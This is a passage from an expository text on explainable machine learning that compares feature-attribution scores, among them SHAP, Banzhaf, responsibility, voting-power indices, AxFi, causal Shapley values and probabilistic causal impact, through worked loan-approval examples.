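- **Consistency:** if the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its number must not fall.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all three, so any method of this form that gives different numbers breaks local accuracy or consistency.

The argument from the axioms is the strongest formal one for SHAP scores, but it applies only after someone has chosen the game. Lundberg and Lee state their theorem for a given way of representing missing features. The expected output can be computed from the conditional distribution of the missing features or from their marginal distribution, which ignores the values already known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the resulting scores generally differ when features are correlated. Bienvenu and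 colleagues prove that the scores in a family for database rows, built from minimal sets of rows that support a query answer, are also Shapley values, but of other games. The axioms therefore justify how SHAP divides the total, but the use of the expected output needs a separate justification.

### SHAP scores for the loan applicant

Suppose again that the four conditions in the loan rule are independent and that each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The bank accepts 13 of the 16 possible inputs, so the baseline expected output is 13/16. The applicant is accepted, so their output is 1, and the Shapley scores divide the difference of 3/16 among the features.

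If the bank knows only that condition A holds, it refuses when P, C and B all fail, so the probability of acceptance is 7/8. The same is true for P alone. Every coalition that contains C, B or both A and P guarantees acceptance. These are the terms for the credit score, C:

| Features already present | Probability before adding C | Probability after | Contribution | Weight | Weighted contribution |
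|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13/16 | 1 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 9/192 |
| A | 7/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 2/192 |
| P | 7/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 2/192 |
| Any other coalition without C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/12 or 1/4 | 0 |

The credit score therefore has a SHAP score of 13/192, and so does the balance, B, which plays the same role in the rule. Age contributes 1/16 when it comes first and 1/8 when only P is present. Its score is 1/16 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/12 = 5/192, and the purpose of the loan has the same score. The total is 13/192 + 13/192 + 5/192 + 5/192 = 36/192 = 3/16, which satisfies efficiency.

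SHAP thus breaks the four-way tie under responsibility and RESP, ranking C and B above the other two because each is sufficient alone. The scores also account for overlap. C and B would each add 3/16 if they came first, but together they add only 3/16, so neither is credited with the full amount.

All four scores are small because this bank accepts most of the possible inputs. If it had refused the applicant, the scores would have summed to 13/16. A small score can therefore mean that the outcome was common, so the relative sizes of the scores are a better guide to the features' importance than the raw numbers.

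### Negative scores

COUNTER and RESP scores are never negative when the outcome being explained is 1, because no replacement value can raise the output above 1. SHAP scores can be negative, and Bertossi and colleagues found negative scores in their experiments. A negative score means the feature's value made the outcome less likely on average.

The earlier bank that ignores balances and accepts if (A and P) or C refuses an applicant who meets only condition A. With the same uniform probabilities as before, the baseline probability of refusal is 3/8. Learning that the applicant is over 20 lowers it to 1/4, since being over 20 helps anyone who wants a loan for education. If the poor credit score is already known, learning the age lowers the probability of refusal from 3/4 to 1/2. Once the purpose is known, age makes no difference. The SHAP score of age is therefore −1/8 × 1/3 − 1/4 × 1/6 =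 −1/12. Some researchers regard this nonzero score as a defect, because age is an irrelevant feature for this applicant. The purpose scores 7/24 and the credit score 10/24.

The sign of each score depends on which outcome we explain. If we gave acceptance the value 1 instead, all three scores would change sign but keep their size. Štrumbelj and Kononenko interpret the scores by both size and sign. In one of their examples, two classifiers predict whether an adult woman travelling third class survived the sinking of the Titanic. A neural network gives her a lower chance of survival than a simpler classifier does, and according to the scores, the difference comes from a much larger negative contribution from her ticket class. A ranking by size alone would show that ticket class affected the neural network's prediction, but not that it lowered her predicted chance of survival.

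### The Banzhaf value

The Shapley value is one of several ways to average marginal contributions. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, compare it with the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The Banzhaf value again sums over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions without i, equally weighted, as if a coin toss decided whether each of the other players is present. Most of these coalitions are of middling size, so those sizes dominate the value. With eight players, coalitions of three or four others have 55% of the total weight, compared with 25% under the Shapley value. The empty coalition has a weight of 1/128 under Banzhaf and 1/8 under Shapley.

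In the loan example, the Banzhaf value is 7/128 for C and B and 3/128 for A and P. The order is the same as under SHAP, but the gap is a little narrower because C contributes most when no other feature is present, and Banzhaf gives that case less weight. The four values sum to 5/32 rather than 3/16. Banzhaf satisfies symmetry and the dummy axiom but not efficiency, so its values are not shares of the difference between the outcome and the baseline. This may not matter to someone who wants only a ranking, and the choice between Banzhaf and SHAP then depends on which coalitions should count most.

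### The link between SHAP and counterfactual causes

Bertossi and colleagues connect SHAP with their causal scores by splitting it according to coalition size. Only one coalition of size n − 1 leaves out feature i, namely the one that contains all the other features. Its weight is (n − 1)! × 0!/n! = 1/n. When i joins it, the whole entity is fixed, so the contribution is

f(x) − E[f(y) | y agrees with x on every feature except i],

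which is exactly COUNTER(x, i). The part of the SHAP score that comes from coalitions of size n − 1 is therefore COUNTER(x, i)/n.

The refused applicant at the bank that ignores balances has three features, so the last part of each SHAP score is a third of the feature's COUNTER score:

| Feature | COUNTER | No features present | One present | Two present (COUNTER/3) | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
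| Age | 0 | −1/24 | −1/24 | 0 | −2/24 |
| Purpose | 1/2 | 1/24 | 2/24 | 4/24 | 7/24 |
| Credit score | 1/2 | 3/24 | 3/24 | 4/24 | 10/24 |

The purpose and the credit score tie under COUNTER, but their SHAP scores differ because they contribute different amounts when the bank knows less about the applicant.

Every SHAP score therefore includes the averaged but-for test as one of n equally weighted parts. COUNTER corresponds to Naudot and colleagues' counterfactual index, which measures only what a player adds to all the others. COUNTER, SHAP and the Banzhaf value thus use the same marginal contributions with different weights. In SHAP and the Banzhaf value, the but-for test's weight shrinks as the number of features grows. With 20 features, it is 1/20 in SHAP and 1/524,288 in the Banzhaf value.

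RESP fits this pattern only when the contingency is empty. SHAP either fixes a feature at the entity's value or draws it at random, so no part of the score corresponds to giving other features particular new values. For the applicant whom the first bank accepted, COUNTER is zero for every feature. The SHAP score of 3/16 comes entirely from coalitions of no features or one feature, while the RESP scores come from contingency sets of two features.

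Bertossi and colleagues conclude that RESP and SHAP are somewhat correlated but are based on different principles, and that SHAP has no causal meaning. But Datta and colleagues call their own measures causal, because replacing a feature at random separates its effect from the effects of correlated features. In their example, a moving company hires by ability to lift weights, which is correlated with gender. Giving the women in the data a random gender does not change how many of them the classifier would hire, so gender has no influence on its decisions. This is a causal finding about the classifier's inputs and output, but an average over many partly random inputs does not test whether one applicant's result would have been different but for a particular feature.

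A feature's SHAP score can be negative even when its responsibility and COUNTER score are positive. Suppose a classifier has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if all four are "yes", or if the first and at least one other are "no". For an entity with four "yes" values, changing any one feature changes the outcome, so each has responsibility 1 and, with uniform probabilities, a COUNTER score of 1/2. The first feature's average contributions to coalitions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 features are −3/8, −1/4, 0 and 1/2. Its SHAP score is the average of these, −1/32, while the other features score 17/96 each. Reading the negative score as a lack of support for the outcome would miss that changing the first feature alone reverses the decision.

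## Scores built from minimal sufficient sets

Researchers in formal explainability use automated reasoners to prove facts about classifiers. Many object to ranking features by their effect on an average output, because a feature can affect the average without helping to guarantee the outcome. For the applicant who meets only the age condition at the bank that ignores balances, age is irrelevant, yet its SHAP score is −1/12. Age would score zero if scores came only from the sets of features that provably guarantee the outcome.

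Biradar and colleagues add that methods like SHAP usually run the classifier on a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they can miss what it does elsewhere. A sufficient set computed from the classifier's structure holds for every possible input. In their experiments, scores built from such sets revealed a classifier's disguised reliance on race or gender far more often than SHAP did. However, computing the scores this way requires a full description of the classifier and may require listing a huge number of sets.

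### Sufficiency as a vote

Létoffé and colleagues argue that ranking features resembles measuring power in a committee more than dividing money. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik defined a member's power as "the chance he has of being critical to the success of a winning coalition". A winning coalition has enough votes to pass a motion, and a member is critical if the coalition would lose without that member's vote.

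If features are the voters, a set of features wins when it is sufficient for the outcome. A feature is critical to a sufficient set if removing it makes the set insufficient. The loan rule is equivalent to a vote in which C and B have two votes each and A and P have one each. The applicant's sufficient sets are exactly the sets with at least two votes.

The characteristic function of this game is v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient and v(S) = 0 if it is not. The Shapley value of the game is the Shapley-Shubik score. Fixing the features at the entity's values one at a time eventually makes the fixed set sufficient, and the feature added at that point is critical for that order. A feature's score is the proportion of all possible orders in which it is critical.

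The loan example has 24 orders. The credit score is critical in the six orders that start with it and in the four orders where it comes second, after age or purpose. Its score is therefore 10/24 = 5/12, and the balance has the same score. Age is critical only in the two orders where purpose comes first and age second, so age scores 1/12, and purpose also scores 1/12.

The Banzhaf score is the Banzhaf value of the same game, so all eight sets without the credit score count equally. Adding the credit score makes three of them sufficient (the empty set, {A} and {P}), so its Banzhaf score is 3/8. Age scores 1/8 because adding it makes only {P} sufficient.

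SHAP uses the same averaging formula as Shapley-Shubik and ranks the loan features in the same order, but it values coalitions differently. Under SHAP, age contributes by making acceptance more likely even when the bank knows nothing else. In the sufficiency game, age alone contributes nothing because the bank could still refuse. The credit score's value is therefore five times that of age under Shapley-Shubik, compared with 2.6 times under SHAP.

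A sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are fixed, so no feature can have a negative score in this game. In the four-feature classifier for which SHAP gives a counterfactual cause a score of −1/32, only the set of all four features is sufficient, so each feature has a Shapley-Shubik score of 1/4.

An irrelevant feature, meaning one that belongs to no minimal sufficient set, always scores zero. Removing a critical feature from a sufficient set makes the set insufficient, so every minimal sufficient set inside the original set must contain that feature. An irrelevant feature is therefore never critical.

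### Scores that use only the minimal sets

The set {A, C} is sufficient for the loan, but age adds nothing to it. In a minimal sufficient set, by contrast, every member is critical. Biradar and colleagues define three scores that use only these sets:

- **Holler-Packel index:** the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain the feature.
- **Deegan-Packel index:** the sum of 1/|S| over all minimal sufficient sets S that contain the feature.
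- **Responsibility index:** 1/|S| for the smallest minimal sufficient set S that contains the feature, or 0 if there is none.

The first two come from the study of voting power. Deegan-Packel in effect divides one point equally among the members of each minimal sufficient set, so the scores sum to the number of sets. The responsibility index adapts Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one that satisfies its own list of properties.

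The applicant's minimal sufficient sets are {A, P}, {C} and {B}, which give these scores:

| Score | C (credit score) | B (balance) | A (age) | P (purpose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility index | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Banzhaf | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Holler-Packel ties all four features because each belongs to exactly one set. It does not account for set size, the reason Biradar and colleagues gave for considering the credit score more relevant than age. The other four scores rank C and B above A and P.

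In 2023, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey independently developed formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by how often it appears in the minimal sufficient sets. They also proposed a weighted version. According to Biradar and colleagues, the unweighted and weighted versions correspond exactly to the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices, respectively. Some papers divide the scores by the total number of minimal sufficient sets, which does not affect the ranking.

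Létoffé and colleagues propose a coverage score, which is the fraction of possible inputs that share the entity's values on at least one minimal sufficient set containing the feature. Half of the 16 possible loan inputs have a good credit score, and a quarter have both the right age and the right purpose. The coverage scores are therefore 1/2 for C and B and 1/4 for A and P.

### Size against number

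Deegan-Packel gives a feature a higher score for belonging to small sets and for belonging to many sets, and these two criteria can favor different features. Suppose another bank accepts anyone with a good credit score. It also accepts anyone over 20 who has an education loan, a sufficient balance or a steady job. For an applicant who meets all five conditions, the minimal sufficient sets are the credit score alone and three pairs, each combining age with the loan, the balance or the job.

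| Score | Credit score | Age | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 3 | Age |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 3/2 | Age |
| Responsibility index | 1 | 1/2 | Credit score |
| Shapley-Shubik | 11/20 | 6/20 | Credit score |

Both rankings are defensible. The credit score alone would have been enough to secure the loan, while age appears in three of the four minimal sufficient sets. Logical guarantees ensure that the sets are correct, but they do not determine how much weight a small set should have relative to several larger ones.

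Bienvenu and colleagues make this choice explicit in their scores for database rows. They call a set of rows a minimal support if it makes a query answer hold and no smaller set within it does. A row's score is a weighted sum of minimal supports:

score(i) = Σ w(k, n),

where the sum runs over the minimal supports that contain row i, k is the size of each support and n is the number of rows in the database. They suggest scoring classifiers in the same way, with features in place of rows and minimal sufficient sets in place of minimal supports. Irrelevant features would then score zero, which they see as a remedy for a theoretical weakness of SHAP.

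A constant weight gives Holler-Packel, and a weight of 1/k gives Deegan-Packel. Bienvenu and colleagues also describe two more extreme weights:

- **w = 2^(−kn)** puts size first. No number of larger sets can outweigh one smaller set. If two features have smallest sets of equal size, the feature with more sets of that size ranks higher. This ranking agrees with the responsibility index but breaks many of its ties.
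- **w = 1 + 2^(−kn)** puts number first. The whole-number part of a feature's score is its Holler-Packel index, and the remainder breaks ties in favour of smaller sets.

With the five-condition rule, the size-first weight assigns 1/32 to the credit score and 3/1,024 to age, while the number-first weight ranks age higher. In the original loan example, both weights rank C and B above A and P. The number-first weight thus breaks the Holler-Packel tie and never ranks a feature above one that belongs to more sets.

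These weighted sums are also Shapley values of other games. In the game for the Deegan-Packel index, a coalition's worth is the number of minimal sufficient sets it contains. Each minimal sufficient set of size k contributes 1/k to each of its members, and a feature's total is its Deegan-Packel index. Deegan-Packel and Shapley-Shubik both satisfy Shapley's axioms, each for its own game, so the axioms are not a basis for choosing between them.

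Unlike Deegan-Packel scores, Shapley-Shubik scores always sum to 1. Suppose the original bank starts accepting anyone who has a guarantor, and the applicant has one. The credit score's Shapley-Shubik score falls from 5/12 to 3/10, and age's falls from 1/12 to 1/20. Their Deegan-Packel scores stay at 1 and 1/2 because the minimal sufficient sets containing them do not change.

Bienvenu and colleagues argue that this sensitivity makes Shapley-Shubik harder to interpret. But the score falls because an applicant with more grounds for acceptance depends less on each of them. Responsibility also falls, from 1/3 to 1/4. Shapley-Shubik accounts for how all the minimal sets overlap, whereas a weighted sum treats them separately and is simpler to explain. Bienvenu and colleagues find no conceptual reason to say either approach gives better explanations.

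### Sets to fix and sets to change

Responsibility and the responsibility index have similar names and formulas, but they rank the original loan applicant's features differently. All four features tie under responsibility, which here depends on the smallest minimal change set, while the responsibility index ranks C and B above A and P.

The applicant has three grounds for acceptance that share no features. A change has to break every ground to end the acceptance, so each minimal change set has three features, one from each ground, and all four features have equal responsibility. Holding every feature in one ground fixed is enough to secure the acceptance. Because the grounds differ in size, the responsibility index varies across the features.

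Létoffé and colleagues describe the two scores as duals, meaning that swapping minimal sufficient sets and minimal change sets turns one into the other. The responsibility index does not always separate features better. They use a rule of the form x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4)), which could describe a bank that requires applicants to be over 20 and to have either a good credit score or both a sufficient balance and a steady job. For an applicant who meets all four conditions, the sets are:

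- Minimal sufficient sets: {age, credit} and {age, balance, job}.
- Minimal change sets: {age}, {credit, balance} and {credit, job}.

| Feature | Responsibility | Responsibility index | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1/2 | 7/12 |
| Credit score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/12 |
| Balance | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Job | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

Age is the only counterfactual cause, and responsibility ranks it first. The responsibility index ties age with the credit score, because the smallest sufficient set containing age has two members. Responsibility, however, gives the credit score, the balance and the job the same value. Responsibility is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what could have lost them the loan, while the responsibility index is more useful for finding the smallest set of features that guarantees acceptance.

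Shapley-Shubik makes both distinctions. Létoffé and colleagues prove that it gives the same scores whether the game is about fixing features or changing them. As with SHAP, the feature that is critical in a joining order in one game is also critical in the reverse order in the other. The Banzhaf score is also the same in both games.

### Credit for excluding some of the alternatives

In the sufficiency game, every insufficient set has value zero, even if it comes close to guaranteeing the outcome. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, argue that this discards useful information. Fixing a set of features excludes every input that differs from the entity on at least one of them. One insufficient set may exclude most of the inputs that would change the outcome, while another excludes none. Their AxFi scores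 give credit for partial exclusion.

AxFi stands for "adversarial examples-based feature importance". An adversarial example is usually an input altered slightly to make a classifier change its answer. Huang and colleagues count only examples that change no more features than necessary, so the changed features form a minimal change set.

Let Y₁, …, Yₘ be the entity's minimal change sets. The weight wⱼ is the number of ways to assign new values to the features in Yⱼ that change the outcome. The worth of a set S of fixed features is

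v(S) = (1/m) × Σ wⱼ, summed over every Yⱼ that shares a feature with S.

Fixing a single feature of Yⱼ is enough to exclude all wⱼ inputs, because each of them changes every feature in Yⱼ. As features join in a random order, the first member of Yⱼ to be fixed gets all the credit for that change set. Each member is equally likely to come first, so the Shapley version of AxFi is

AxFi(i) = (1/m) × Σ wⱼ/|Yⱼ|, summed over every Yⱼ that contains feature i.

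In the Banzhaf version, the denominator is 2^(|Yⱼ|−1) instead of |Yⱼ|.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the scores with a classifier that has three features. The first and third have three possible values each, and the second has two. For their chosen entity, the minimal change sets are the three possible pairs of features:

| Minimal change set | Outcome-changing inputs | Credit per member, before dividing by m = 3 |
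|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 1 |

The AxFi scores are 5/6 for the first feature, 1/2 for the second and 1 for the third. The same three pairs are the minimal sufficient sets, so Holler-Packel, Deegan-Packel, the responsibility index and Shapley-Shubik each give all three features the same score. AxFi ranks the third feature highest because fixing it excludes six of the seven inputs, compared with five for the first feature and three for the second.

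The original loan applicant has two minimal change sets, {A, B, C} and {P, B, C}, and each leads to one refusal. Fixing only the credit score excludes both refusals, so its value is 1. Fixing only the age excludes one of them, so its value is 1/2, compared with 0 in the sufficiency game. B and C each have an AxFi score of 1/2 × (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/3, and A and P score 1/6 each. AxFi leaves out the refusal in which all four features change, because a smaller change would be enough, whereas SHAP counts all three refusals.

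AxFi also has an unweighted version, which sets every wⱼ to 1. The weights make no difference for this applicant, because a yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value. Huang and colleagues prove that the unweighted Shapley version is equivalent to the Deegan-Packel index applied to minimal change sets. AxFi is therefore closer to responsibility than its definition in terms of fixed features suggests, but it adds up credit from all the change sets instead of using only the smallest.

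Irrelevant features score zero because they belong to no minimal change set, and every relevant feature scores above zero. For the applicant refused by the bank that ignores balances, AxFi gives partial credit to purpose and credit score (1/2 each) and 0 to age, whereas SHAP gives age a nonzero score.

However, adding up credit can give a feature that changes the decision by itself the same score as one that cannot. At the bank that requires applicants to be over 20, changing the age alone reverses the acceptance, but changing the credit score reverses it only if the balance or the job also changes. Age receives one point from {age}, and the credit score receives half a point from each of its two change sets. Dividing by m = 3 gives both features an AxFi score of 1/3.

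## Scores that use a causal model of the inputs

The scores described so far let every feature vary on its own, even when changing one would change another, such as a job loss reducing a bank balance. Critics argue that this can identify the wrong feature as responsible. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whose high expenses cause a negative cash flow. An explanation based on changing the cash flow directly would not show that the expenses caused it.

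Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) make a similar case in *Causal Shapley Values*, using a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They compare an autumn day and a winter day, both at 13°C, which is low for autumn and high for winter. If the model relies mostly on temperature, a score that treats season and temperature as unrelated explains both predictions in the same way. They find this counterintuitive, because people usually compare an event with what is normal in the circumstances.

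A causal model of the inputs uses structural equations, as Halpern and Pearl do, to describe how some features depend on others. In the bike example, the season sets the normal temperature, and chance variation in the weather adds or subtracts a few degrees. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets feature X to the value x and recomputes the other features from the remaining equations. Setting the season to winter lowers the expected temperature. Setting the temperature to 13°C does not affect the season, but observing 13°C makes some seasons more likely than others.

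Adding these equations makes a score reflect how the input values came about, as well as how the prediction depends on them. For the moving company that hires by ability to lift weights, gender has no direct effect on the classifier's output. But if gender affects lifting ability, it is part of the reason a particular applicant was rejected, and a score with a causal model gives gender some of the credit.

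### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

An ordinary Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the features can join. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow unequal weights:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [v(features before i in π, together with i) − v(features before i in π)],

where the sum runs over all orders π and the weights w(π) add up to 1. To build in causal knowledge, the analyst gives zero weight to every order that puts an effect before its known cause. Season must then join before temperature, so it gets the credit for everything it reveals about the temperature. An analyst who prefers explanations in terms of immediate causes can reverse the orders.

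The causal knowledge can be incomplete. As the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, an analyst who knows of only one root cause can place it first and weight all orders of the other features equally. With no causal knowledge, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

Asymmetric Shapley values satisfy the efficiency, dummy and additivity axioms but not symmetry. Frye and colleagues deliberately drop symmetry because it splits credit equally between a cause and its effect when both carry the same information, which can hide a known causal relationship.

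Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders at equal weight and change the worth of a coalition instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Causal Shapley values use the distribution that the missing features would have if someone set the features in S to the entity's values. Asymmetric Shapley values instead use the distribution among cases that happen to have those values. The causal Shapley value is the ordinary Shapley value of the resulting game, so it satisfies all four axioms. However, the dummy axiom now guarantees a zero score for fewer features. A feature that the classifier does not use can get a nonzero score, because it can change a coalition's worth through the features it influences.

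### How credit moves along a chain

Suppose the bike model predicts 100 more rentals for each degree above the yearly average temperature and does not use the season at all. On a December day, the temperature is 4 degrees below the yearly average, so the prediction is 400 below average. A normal December day is 10 degrees below the yearly average. The two possible orders give:

- **Season first.** Setting the season lowers the expected temperature by 10 degrees and the expected prediction by 1,000. The actual temperature is 6 degrees above the December norm, which adds 600.
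- **Temperature first.** Setting the temperature lowers the prediction by 400. The season then adds nothing, because the temperature is already fixed.

The causal Shapley value averages over the two orders, which gives −500 for season and +100 for temperature. The asymmetric value uses only the order with season first. Marginal Shapley values, which ignore any link between the features, give temperature the whole −400. The table adds an October day with the same temperature, assuming that a normal October day is 2 degrees above the yearly average.

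| Score | December: season | December: temperature | October: season | October: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −400 | 0 | −400 |
| Causal | −500 | +100 | +100 | −500 |
| Asymmetric | −1,000 | +600 | +200 | −600 |

In general, suppose both features average zero, the prediction is βx₂, and the first feature shifts the expected value of the second to αx₁. The causal scores for the first and second features are then ½αβx₁ and βx₂ − ½αβx₁, and the asymmetric scores are αβx₁ and βx₂ − αβx₁. The term αβx₁ is the indirect effect of the first feature. Marginal scores credit it to the second feature, causal scores split it equally between the two, and asymmetric scores credit all of it to the first feature, the root cause.

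Heskes and colleagues found the same pattern with real data from 2011 and 2012. Their model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, two days with almost identical temperatures. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and gave most of the credit to temperature. The asymmetric scores gave most of it to the season, and the causal scores gave credit to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues accept that the choice between causal and asymmetric scores may depend on context, since people often blame the root cause most when events follow one another in time. They did not test which explanations people find more useful.

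Causal scores depend on the direction of the arrows as well as the strength of the association. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea and does not use obesity, which often occurs with apnoea. If obesity contributes to apnoea, it deserves some credit. If a genetic predisposition causes both, changing a person's weight would not affect the apnoea, so the causal score for obesity is zero. Asymmetric scores cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence, and they give obesity credit in both cases.

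The same data can fit either causal explanation, so the analyst has to choose between them. The software package *shapr* (2025), which computes both kinds of score, requires the analyst to put the features in causal order and to group those whose order is unknown. For causal scores, the analyst must also specify whether a hidden common cause explains the associations within each group.

Restricting the orders also means that an arrow with no effect can change the scores. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes". With equal probabilities, the expected output is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 after either feature becomes known. When the output is 1, whichever feature comes second gets the full 1/2, so each has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst adds a zero-strength arrow from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric scores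 become 0 and 1/2, although nothing about the features or the model has changed. The causal scores stay at 1/4 each, which makes them the safer choice when the analyst is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the causal model.

### A refusal without a credit check

A causal model can also describe the steps inside the decision procedure. Rafal Urbaniak and co-authors use this idea in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. Their example is the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks credit only for men and refuses everyone else. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies for a loan, and the bank refuses her without checking her credit.

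Judged only by its inputs and outputs, the bank accepts men with good credit and refuses everyone else. Alice would have to change both her gender and her credit to get the loan, so each has responsibility 1/2. With uniform probabilities, each also has a SHAP score of 1/8. Their causal Shapley values are equal too, because neither feature influences the other. All three scores therefore rank gender and credit equally, even though the bank never looked at Alice's credit.

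Halpern's modified definition breaks the tie once the model includes a variable for whether the applicant failed a credit check. Alice did not fail one. If we hold that variable at "no" and change her gender, the bank approves the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. Her credit is not an actual cause because improving it never helps a woman at this bank, whatever we hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues support this verdict by tracing the procedure step by step. Alice's gender leads to the refusal, while her credit doesn't affect any step that leads to it.

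Holding "failed check" at "no" for a man with bad credit creates a strange case in which the bank checks him and he somehow passes. Chockler and Halpern's doubts about contingencies that contradict the story apply here too. The tracing argument does not depend on such a contingency and supports the verdict better.

### Probabilistic causal impact

Finding an actual cause can require a search through a huge number of variable sets. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with an average, which they call probabilistic causal impact (PCI). A variable held at its actual value is a witness. The calculation has six steps:

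1. List the candidate causes, here gender and credit, and the possible witnesses, here "failed check".
2. Draw at random a set of candidate causes to change and a set of witnesses to hold.
3. Draw alternative values for those candidate causes, and draw the chance events in the model.
4. To test sufficiency, run the model with the candidate causes at their actual values and see whether the outcome still occurs.
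5. To test necessity, run it again with the alternative values, but with the same chance events and witnesses, and see whether the outcome changes.
6. Repeat many times. A feature's score is the proportion of draws that include it among the candidate causes and pass both tests.

Halpern's definition requires only one suitable witness set to establish a cause, whereas PCI gives a feature a higher score if many of the likely witness sets reveal its effect.

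Urbaniak and colleagues apply the score to a version of the bank with chance events. The bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and it refuses anyone it does not check. Of the applicants who pass the check, it approves all the men and 90% of the women. Of those who fail, it approves 5% of the men and none of the women. Half of all applicants are women, and half have good credit.

With probability 0.7, the bank would check Alice only if she were a man. With probability 0.2, it would check her whether she were a man or a woman, and with probability 0.1, it would not check her at all. The table gives her chance of approval after each change. In the last case, it is always zero.

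| What changes | Checked only as a man, witness free | Checked only as a man, "failed check" held at "no" | Checked either way, witness free | Checked either way, "failed check" held at "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The three changes are equally likely, and so are the two witness choices, so there are six equally likely draws. Alice's actual values always lead to a refusal, so every draw passes the sufficiency test. Gender changes in the first and third rows, so its score is 0.7 × 3.05/6 + 0.2 × 1.15/6 = 0.394. Credit changes in the second and third rows, and its score is 0.7 × 2/6 + 0.2 × 1.95/6 = 0.298.

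Urbaniak and colleagues report lower totals, 0.263 and 0.199, because their calculation multiplies twice instead of once by 2/3, the probability that a draw includes the feature. The ranking is the same. The next table uses their figures and adds Bob, a man with bad credit whom the bank also refused.

| Score for the refusal | Alice: gender | Alice: credit | Bob: gender | Bob: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
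| SHAP and causal Shapley | 0.107 | 0.174 | −0.107 | 0.343 |
| PCI without a witness | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.038 | 0.228 |
| PCI with the witness | 0.263 | 0.199 | 0.019 | 0.119 |

SHAP ranks Alice's credit above her gender because, across the bank's applicants, good credit raises the chance of approval by 52 percentage points on average, compared with 38 for being male. Only PCI with the witness ranks Alice's gender first. Urbaniak and colleagues also object that SHAP gives gender the same magnitude for Alice and Bob. But the signs differ, and they correctly show that being a woman made Alice's refusal more likely and being a man made Bob's less likely.

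Adding "failed check" to the list of features does not fix causal Shapley values. For Alice, credit still scores higher than gender (0.176 versus 0.097). Bob's scores are undefined because calculating them requires the bank's approval rate for people who have good credit and fail the check, and no such people exist.

SHAP's ranking, which puts credit first, is still useful for finding the single change that would have helped Alice most. With good credit, she would have had an 18% chance of approval, compared with 4.5% if she had been a man with bad credit. PCI's ranking is better for explaining what happened in the bank.

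### Choices behind the PCI score

Alice's ranking depends on the witness, so an analyst who leaves "failed check" out of the model gets the opposite ranking. The scores also depend on how many features each draw changes. In the first table, most of credit's score comes from draws that also change gender. If each draw changed only one feature, gender would score about four times as high as credit instead of a third higher.

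This is clearer in the version of the bank without chance events. Under the same drawing rule, gender gets a score of 1/2 and credit gets 1/3, although credit is not an actual cause. With one change per draw, credit gets zero. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend single changes when the ranking stays stable as the draws grow larger, and advise analysts to check that stability before making serious decisions.

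Urbaniak and colleagues also compare the methods on a chain in which a signal X affects M, and M affects Y. When all three variables equal 1, SHAP and causal Shapley values give X and M 0.25 each, while PCI without witnesses gives X 0.249 and M 0.283. They count the higher score for M, the direct cause, as a success, but they acknowledge that ranking direct causes higher is a convention and that the opposite ranking would be equally principled.

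A more important difference is that Shapley scores cannot explain an ordinary result. In a second case on the same chain, every variable is at its average, so the prediction equals the baseline. Shapley scores divide the difference between the two among the variables, so here they are all zero. PCI still gives X 0.154 and M 0.189, because changing either would change the outcome.

### Tests of PCI

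Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a set of features is an actual cause exactly when it has a positive score under their method and no smaller set within it does. One condition is that the other candidates never completely determine a candidate cause. The result concerns sets, so it does not prevent a feature like Alice's credit from getting a positive score.

PCI also gave the expected verdict in all ten checks on an artificial model built with known answers. The model includes ordinary causes, pairs of causes where either one is enough for the outcome, a cause that another one prevents from acting, and an irrelevant variable.

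PCI's main practical advantage is speed. On a family of problems based on the rock-throwing story, an exact search for actual causes ran out of time at about 17 variables. A version of PCI with only the necessity test reached roughly 73–145 variables, with an hour of computing for each problem size. It gives some wrong answers even on problems of moderate size, identifying the right causes more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables according to one passage of the paper, and up to 89 variables according to another.

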